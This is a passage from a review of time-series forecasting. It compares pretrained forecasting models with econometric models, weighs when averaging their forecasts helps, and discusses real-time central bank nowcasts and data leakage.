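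At 22 days, the pool had a lower overall loss than either member, even though it beat both on only 11 assets. This is possible because the better member varies from asset to asset. For example, if TTM's loss relative to the econometric model is 0.90 on one asset and 1.10 on another, and the pool's is 0.94 and 1.03, the pool is less accurate than the better model on both assets. But its average relative loss is 0.985, lower than the 1.00 average of each model.

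Which model was more accurate also changed over time, switching about seven times per asset across blocks of 126 trading days. Choosing a model by its recent record would therefore often have meant using the worse one, which is the main practical argument for combining them. Weights estimated by the Bates–Granger method gave TTM an average weight of 0.82 at 22 days and did worse there than equal weights.

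### Why such similar forecasts were worth averaging

At the one-day horizon, the errors of TTM and Log-HAR had a median correlation of 0.973. Even with errors this correlated, averaging could help because the models' RMSEs differed by less than 1%. When two models are that close in accuracy, their average can beat the better one at correlations up to about 0.985. The correlation was low enough for the average to win on 37 of the 50 assets. At 22 days, the models differed more in accuracy, and the correlation was low enough on only seven.

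That condition applies to squared error. For QLIKE, Brini uses a counterpart of the ambiguity decomposition, which is exact for the harmonic mean of the two variance forecasts, $F_H=2/(1/F_1+1/F_2)$:

$$\frac{L(F_1,V)+L(F_2,V)}{2}-L(F_H,V)=\log\frac{\sqrt{F_1F_2}}{F_H}$$

The right-hand side is the gain from averaging. It depends only on how far apart the forecasts are and is zero when they agree. For forecasts of 1 and 1.2, it is about 0.004, or 2% of TTM's typical one-day loss of 0.19. The average beats the better model only if this gain exceeds half the gap between the two models' losses. For one-day forecasts, half the gap was 0.8% of Log-HAR's loss and the gain was about 1.2%.

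The simple average of the volatility forecasts did slightly better than the harmonic mean because both models' forecasts were too low and the simple average is higher. Differences between the forecasts still explain about 90% of the pool's gain over its average member.

### How much depends on the choice of partner

Brini chose TTM for the pool after seeing that it was the best of the nine pretrained models on the same test data, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. Brini also reports the average of Log-HAR with each of the other eight. Across all nine pairs, the mean relative loss was 1.006 at one day, 1.022 at five days and 1.035 at 22 days. Pairing Log-HAR with a pretrained model chosen at random would therefore have made its forecasts slightly worse on average, but it would have been much safer than using the pretrained model alone, with a relative loss of 1.10 to 1.15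 for the latter.

Averaging Log-HAR with another econometric model helped less than averaging it with TTM. The ordinary HAR model lowered Log-HAR's one-day loss by 0.4%, compared with 2.2% for TTM. A HAR model with an extra term for price jumps lowered it by 1.6%, but only by raising the level of the forecast, and the gain disappeared with the harmonic mean.

At the shorter horizons, correcting the level of Log-HAR worked just as well as pooling it with a pretrained model. With a correction based on its last 250 forecasts, Log-HAR alone had a relative loss of 0.976 at one day and 0.988 at five days, compared with 0.978 and 0.986 for the uncorrected pool. When Brini corrected both members, the pool still beat them at one day, but only by 0.001, and it did not beat them at the longer horizons. The correction made forecasts much worse at 22 days, so the uncorrected pool is the better choice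 there. A forecaster interested in tomorrow's volatility could get most of the benefit of pooling without a pretrained model.

### A pretrained model tuned on econometric simulations

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, bring econometrics into the training data instead of averaging forecasts. Their model, also called MACROCAST, has about one million weights. They first trained it on some ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, breaks and spikes. Then, for each forecast date, they tuned it in four steps:

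1. They took the US macroeconomic data exactly as published at that date.
2. They fitted a dynamic factor model, Bayesian vector autoregressions and a simple autoregression for each series.
3. They simulated 1,200 artificial data sets from these models and assembled another 900 by rearranging blocks of the actual data.
4. They trained the network to forecast random extracts from these 2,100 data sets.

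The last step takes about nine minutes, so a forecaster can repeat it every month. The network learns from the factor model how series move together, and from the vector autoregressions how changes in one series precede changes in another. It never receives a figure published after the forecast date, which rules out leakage through its training data.

The test covered 123 monthly series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out forecasts for the first half of 2020. The table gives the median RMSE relative to an autoregression with one lag.

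| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the autoregression on about 86% of the series at one month and 75% at 12 months, but the typical gains were small, at 2.9% and 0.5% respectively. Its lead over Chronos-2 was even smaller, though Chronos-2 may have benefited from leakage.

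Accuracy differed greatly between series, which the medians don't show. One month ahead, MACROCAST's RMSE for US payroll employment was 25% below the autoregression's, while the factor model's was 13% below. For unemployment, MACROCAST's RMSE was only 4% lower than the autoregression's, compared with 19% lower for both Chronos-2 and the vector autoregression. For housing 12 months ahead, Chronos-2 had a median ratio of 0.762 and MACROCAST 0.921. MACROCAST did best around recessions, but it was less accurate than the autoregression on the federal funds rate in 2022 and 2023, when the rate rose steadily.

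MACROCAST is a hybrid in which econometric models supply training examples. Carriero and colleagues' comparison does not include the network before the monthly tuning, so it does not show how much those examples contributed.

The comparison also doesn't test a combined forecast, but its RMSEs indicate where one might work. For unemployment one month ahead, Chronos-2 and the vector autoregression had nearly equal RMSEs (0.811 and 0.814), so their average would beat both if the correlation between their errors were below 0.99. For the federal funds rate, the vector autoregression's RMSE was 1.8 times MACROCAST's, so their errors would have to be negatively correlated for the average to beat both.

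### Other macroeconomic tests

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar tested a direct combination earlier, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2025). According to their summary in *MACROCAST*, a hybrid of econometric structure and a pretrained model consistently forecast US monthly data more accurately than either kind of model alone. The hybrid is probably the two-stage method described in the section on residual hybrids.

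Brini adds that an earlier version of that study found almost no correlation between the errors of the two kinds of model at short horizons. If this is right, pools should forecast macroeconomic data very well. The finding is surprising, though, because an unforeseen shock affects both models' errors, and the correlation was 0.97 in the volatility data.

Carriero and colleagues also summarise a 2026 study by Guerron-Quintana and co-authors, who compared Chronos-2 with Bayesian vector autoregressions on US data. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, especially in crises. Tuning it on a short macroeconomic sample usually made it less accurate, apparently because it overfitted. The Bank for International Settlements tuned a model, BISTRO, on its own macroeconomic data, and the model correctly predicted that the 2021 rise in inflation would last. Neither result shows whether averaging pretrained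 and econometric forecasts improves accuracy.

The most favourable results for pretrained models are also the least believable. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* tested these models on New Zealand's annual GDP growth one quarter ahead, but did not test any combined forecasts. From 1999 to 2024, a mid-sized Moirai model had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.48 percentage points, compared with 1.44 for a no-change forecast and 1.49 for an ARIMA model. From 2020 to 2022, the largest Moirai model had an MAE of 2.54, compared with 6.42 for the no-change forecast.

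The models received only past growth rates, which contained no sign of the coming lockdowns. Some of the later swings were predictable, because annual growth is bound to be high a year after a slump. But the largest model also had an MAE of 0.15 points in the calm years from 2017 to 2019, less than half the ARIMA model's. The newer Moirai 2 barely beat an autoregression on US data, so leakage through the training data or the test procedure is a likely explanation for much of the gain.

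### Pools of pretrained models

Developers regularly pool pretrained models to rank higher on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with more than 144,000 series from many fields. *TimeCopilot* (2025) reports that a pool of Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex had the best overall score among entries that others could reproduce. *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) combines forecasts from several separately trained models. Both papers combine pretrained models only with one another, not with econometric models.

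*Toto 2.0* (2026) describes a pool that ranked first on the benchmark's measures, tying on one. Boosted trees set the pool's weights, much as they did in the M4 runner-up's method, and gave more weight to the Toto 2.0 models than to any other source. The result is therefore stronger evidence about those models than about the value of adding an econometric one.

*TW3Cast* (2026), which chooses among lightly tuned pretrained models, counted 129 complete entries on 14 September 2026. With that many entries, some of any leader's advantage is probably luck.

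Some of this work includes statistical models, but usually as benchmarks. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025) averages forecasts from an ARIMA model and three methods related to exponential smoothing, then compares pretrained models with that average. Adding a pretrained model to the average would directly test a combination of pretrained and statistical models.

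*Enhancing Transformer-Based Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) combines pretrained models with statistical methods and reports consistent improvements over the pretrained models alone on electricity demand. The combination would also have to beat the statistical methods alone to be better than both of its parts.

Newer models could change some of these results. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), TimesFM 3.0's errors were 2 to 9% lower than TimesFM 2.5's in all eight categories of GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tests. TimesFM 2.5 was already as accurate as Log-HAR one day ahead, so a similar improvement on volatility would make TimesFM 3.0 more accurate than both Log-HAR and TTM at that horizon.

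## Forecasts made in real time

Recording a forecast before its outcome exists is the only sure protection against leakage. Central banks routinely make such forecasts, and some now use a machine-learning model alongside their econometric models and their economists' own forecasts. Published results usually compare the machine-learning forecasts with the others but seldom report how accurate an average of the two is.

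### What a forecast made in advance rules out

Researchers often call a test "real-time" if it uses archived data to limit the model to the figures available on each past date. Such a test is weaker evidence than a record of live forecasts because the researcher already knows what happened next.

| | Revised data in training | Outcomes in a pretrained model's training data | Choosing the model by its results |
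|---|---|---|---|
| Test on today's data | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Test on archived data | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Forecast recorded in advance | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out only if the forecaster names the model in advance |

A bank that runs ten models live and later reports the best one has still chosen with hindsight.

A live record takes years to build. A quarterly record that began in early 2023 had at most 15 outcomes by November 2026. Forecasters also change their models as they find new data or better methods, and each change starts a new record. If a bank redesigns its model every three years, each version produces only 12 forecast errors, too few to rank similar models reliably.

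### The Czech National Bank's GDP nowcasts

The Czech National Bank began using machine learning to estimate current-quarter GDP growth in 2023. Its governor, Aleš Michl, presented the results in *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, a lecture at Kyoto University that the Bank for International Settlements published in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the economists' estimates had an average error of 0.21 percentage points and the machine-learning estimates had one of 0.22.

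The economists and the machine-learning model forecast on the same day with the same data. The bank's data include weekly series such as electricity consumption and truck traffic. The economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgment. The machine-learning model was a single random forest of 1,000 trees that ran without human intervention.

EconoTimes does not give the number of quarters, define "average error", or mention a score for an average of the two forecasts. It refers readers to the Czech National Bank's blog, where *How accurate are AI models at nowcasting GDP?* covers the same subject.

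If the figures are MAEs over 15 quarters, the economists' absolute errors add up to about 0.15 percentage points less than the machine's. Because the figures are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.3, and a single quarter could account for all of it. If the figures are RMSEs and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it would take about 345 quarters for a true gap of this size to give an expected test statistic of 1.96. A gap this small is weak evidence for or against Michl's prediction that the machine would soon be better than the economists.

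Despite the tie, averaging the two forecasts might not improve on the economists' forecasts. If 0.21 and 0.22 are the RMSEs of unbiased forecasts, an equal-weight average would beat the economists only if the correlation between the errors were below 0.91. At a correlation of 0.8, the average's RMSE would be 0.204, 3% lower than the economists'. At 0.95, it would be 0.212, slightly higher than theirs. The correlation could well be that high, because both forecasts used the same data. The bank has both sets of forecasts, so it could calculate the average's error without making new ones.

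The economists' forecast is already a kind of combination, since it draws on multiple models and human judgment. If the forest was one of those models, adding the others and the judgment lowered the error by only about 5%.

### The bank's inflation model

Michl also co-authored *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026), which presents the bank's new inflation model, built from a quantile regression forest. This kind of forest weights past outcomes as an ordinary forest does, but uses the weights to estimate a whole distribution rather than just an average. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value with 90% of the weight at or below it.

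The usual point forecast is the mean or median of this distribution. Blaha and colleagues instead average five quantiles, with weights that change every month:

$$\hat y=w_{10}\,q_{10}+w_{25}\,q_{25}+w_{50}\,q_{50}+w_{75}\,q_{75}+w_{90}\,q_{90}$$

The weights are those that would have given the smallest squared errors over a 12-month window, with an observation's importance halving for every six months of age. They must sum to one. The median's weight must stay between 0.30 and 0.50, those of the 25% and 75% quantiles between 0.15 and 0.35, and those of the outer two quantiles between 0 and 0.15.

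Suppose the five quantiles for monthly inflation are −0.2%, 0%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%. Weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05 give a forecast of 0.245%. If recent forecasts have been too low, the weights can shift toward the higher quantiles, as far as 0, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, which gives 0.395%. The method is meant to offset the bias of a forest trained mostly on years of low inflation.

The table shows the RMSE for monthly headline inflation, in percentage points. The forecasts start after a training period that ended in 2010, and the data run to September 2025.

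| | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, median | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.707 |
| Forest, weighted quantiles | 0.669 | 0.661 | 0.712 | 0.662 |
| Autoregression | 0.710 | 0.740 | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| Pool of about 500 linear quantile regressions | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0.659 |
| No-change forecast | 0.896 | 0.715 | 1.005 | 0.874 |

The weighted quantiles had an RMSE 5 to 8% lower than the best econometric benchmark's at the first three horizons and matched it at 12 months. The gain over the benchmarks was significant at the 5% level only at six months.

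All these results are retrospective, and hindsight probably improved them. Blaha and colleagues tried three weighting schemes and kept the best. The other two beat the best benchmark by only 1 to 4% at the first three horizons. They describe a single data set, not archived versions of it, and they seasonally adjusted every series at the start. If they adjusted them over the whole sample, the figures for 2015, for example, depend partly on later data.

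The model did not predict the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, when inflation rose above the forecast's 95% quantile. Changing the weights could not have prevented this, because every forecast quantile stays within the range of past outcomes. Blaha and colleagues report that the forecast distribution widened once the training data included the surge.

A real-time track record for the published model will take time to build. The paper came out in April 2026, so a 12-month forecast made that month can't be checked until 2027. The Czech National Bank's *Jak přesně vidí náš palantír?* reports that more than nine in ten of the bank's short-term inflation forecasts miss by less than one percentage point, but that figure covers the bank's forecasts in general, not the published model specifically.

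The changing weights apply to the quantiles of one machine-learning model, so these tests are not evidence about combining it with an econometric model. The 12-month results do suggest that the forest and the linear quantile regressions are worth combining. They were so close in accuracy that their average would have beaten both if the correlation between their errors was below 0.99.

### Records from other institutions

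The European Central Bank has used archived data to compare a quantile regression forest with its main econometric models over the 14 quarters from early 2022 to mid-2025 (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025, *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*). The econometric models forecast output in industry, services and construction using factor models and vector autoregressions, then use regressions to convert those forecasts into a forecast of GDP growth.

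Five months before the end of the target quarter, the forest had a higher mean absolute error than the econometric models. It improved as data came in, and by the end of the quarter it was more accurate than they were. Its advantage was largest in 2022, but over a longer period starting in 2017 it was slightly less accurate. Staff projections, which include judgment, were more accurate overall than the econometric models.

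This test used archived data but still involved some hindsight. ECB staff had just redesigned the econometric models, paying particular attention to their accuracy in the years after the pandemic, and then evaluated them on those years. The new models were more accurate than the old ones in that period, but less accurate before the pandemic.

Eraslan and colleagues recommend the forest as a cross-check but do not evaluate an average of its forecasts and the econometric ones. Their results suggest giving the econometric models more weight early in the quarter and the forest more weight late, though estimating a separate weight for each forecast date would leave only 14 observations per date. In the third quarter of 2025, which they follow in detail, the first official estimate was 0.2%. The last econometric forecast was just below that and the forest's was slightly above, so averaging them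 would have cancelled part of the error.

Richardson, Mulder and Vehbi (2018) used real-time indicators to nowcast New Zealand's GDP growth for the 37 quarters from early 2009 to early 2018. The machine-learning models were more accurate than the traditional statistical models, and combining the machine-learning nowcasts with one another improved accuracy further.

New Zealand has since had public nowcasts of both kinds. The Reserve Bank updates its Kiwi-GDP estimate every Friday, using a method based on the New York Fed's factor model. The website interest.co.nz compares it with GDPLive, a Massey University nowcast that uses machine learning. Anyone who saved both estimates before each GDP release could measure how accurate their average was.

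Eurostat's *GDP nowcasting for the euro area and member countries* (2025) compares single models with model averages for the euro area and six of its members from 2021 to 2024. It highlights both penalised regressions and one type of model average as effective, so a good nowcast did not require pooling.

Forecast hubs collect predictions before a deadline, which makes them well suited to testing combined forecasts. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected them for the epidemic, and the M6 competition for financial returns. The Survey of Professional Forecasters covers GDP and inflation, but its participants mix models with judgment, so researchers can't use it to isolate what each family of models contributes.

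### Weights when outcomes arrive late

Estimating pool weights requires past forecast errors, which in real time are known only after a delay. In mid-May 2026, the latest official GDP figure was for the first quarter. A four-quarter-ahead forecast for that quarter dated from early 2025, so the newest usable error came from a forecast about 15 months old. If the models' ranking had changed since then, the weights could not reflect it. A redesigned model's weight would also be based on its predecessor's errors for the first five quarters. The pool for UK inflation dealt with the delay by using more equal weights at longer horizons.

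Revisions cause a different problem. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be two models' errors against the first official figure, and suppose the statistical agency later raises that figure by $v$. Both errors then rise by $v$, and the difference in squared error becomes

$$(e_1+v)^2-(e_2+v)^2=e_1^2-e_2^2+2v\,(e_1-e_2)$$

If the revision is unrelated to the difference between the forecasts and averages zero, the last term only adds noise. If one model tends to predict the revised figure better, the term changes the ranking. Suppose the first figure is 2.1%, the revised figure is 2.5%, and the two models predict 2.0% and 2.4%. The first model is more accurate when judged against the first figure, but much less accurate when judged against the revised one.

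In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested a pool of three forecasts when outcomes arrive late and are later revised. The first forecast comes from a model the user cannot retrain. The second adds a fixed correction learned from past data, and the third adds a correction that keeps learning from recent errors. They update the weights as each outcome arrives, as in the Hedge method, and set the starting weights by running the same updates on earlier data.

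The aim was to avoid being much less accurate than the original forecast. Across 28 pairings of data sets and forecasting models (two of the models were pretrained), accuracy fell by at most 0.15% and rose by at most 11.5%.

Kim and colleagues then applied the method to electricity demand in seven European zones, where grid operators publish a forecast a day ahead, a provisional figure for actual demand soon afterwards, and a settled figure months later. When the pool was trained and scored on the same version of the demand figure, it lowered the mean squared error in all seven zones, by anything from almost nothing to 57%. Correction without pooling raised the error by up to 102% where the operator's forecast was already most accurate.

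When the pool was trained on provisional figures but used to predict settled ones, it improved the forecast in only four of the seven zones, because its members shared a bias. Training on settled figures restored the gain in all seven, even with a 30-day delay. For example, if first estimates of GDP growth are typically 0.3 points too low and every member has learned to predict them, any weighted average of the members will also typically be 0.3 points too low.

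A GDP forecaster therefore has to decide which release to predict before estimating any weights. Eraslan and colleagues scored every forecast against the first estimate, which comes out about 30 days after the quarter ends. A forecaster interested in the settled figure may have to wait years for it, and the models may have changed by then.

Kim and colleagues also found that the method needs a long stream of outcomes, and that the members of the combination must change slowly relative to the delay. Quarterly GDP may not meet either condition. Kim and colleagues inferred these conditions from cases where the method had failed, and their worst-case figures apply only to data that meet them. The study is also retrospective, because they applied the corrections and weights afterwards to forecasts the operators had issued live.

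### Live gains and retrospective gains

*Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (Gawthorpe, 2021) found that a random forest's one-step-ahead forecasts were more accurate than those of the Czech National Bank and the Ministry of Finance. In the bank's own live comparison, a random forest was as accurate as the bank's economists or very slightly less accurate. The two comparisons used different forests and periods, so the live result doesn't refute the earlier one. But a forest tested on past data may have used figures that the bank lacked at the time, while both sides had the same data in the live comparison.

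*Forecasting Czech GDP using mixed frequency data models*, an earlier test of econometric models on unrevised figures for 2005 to 2014, also found that the bank's forecasts were more accurate at short horizons. At longer horizons, some of the models were as accurate as the bank or slightly better.

Retrospective gains are even harder to trust when the forecasts come from language models. In *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, the Czech National Bank asked several models to forecast inflation from each quarter between early 2019 and late 2024 and told them to use only information available at the time. OpenAI's o1 had an RMSE of 5.28, 4% below the 5.48 of the bank's core model. But o1 came out in 2024, after most of the outcomes were known, and telling it to ignore later information can't remove that information from its training.
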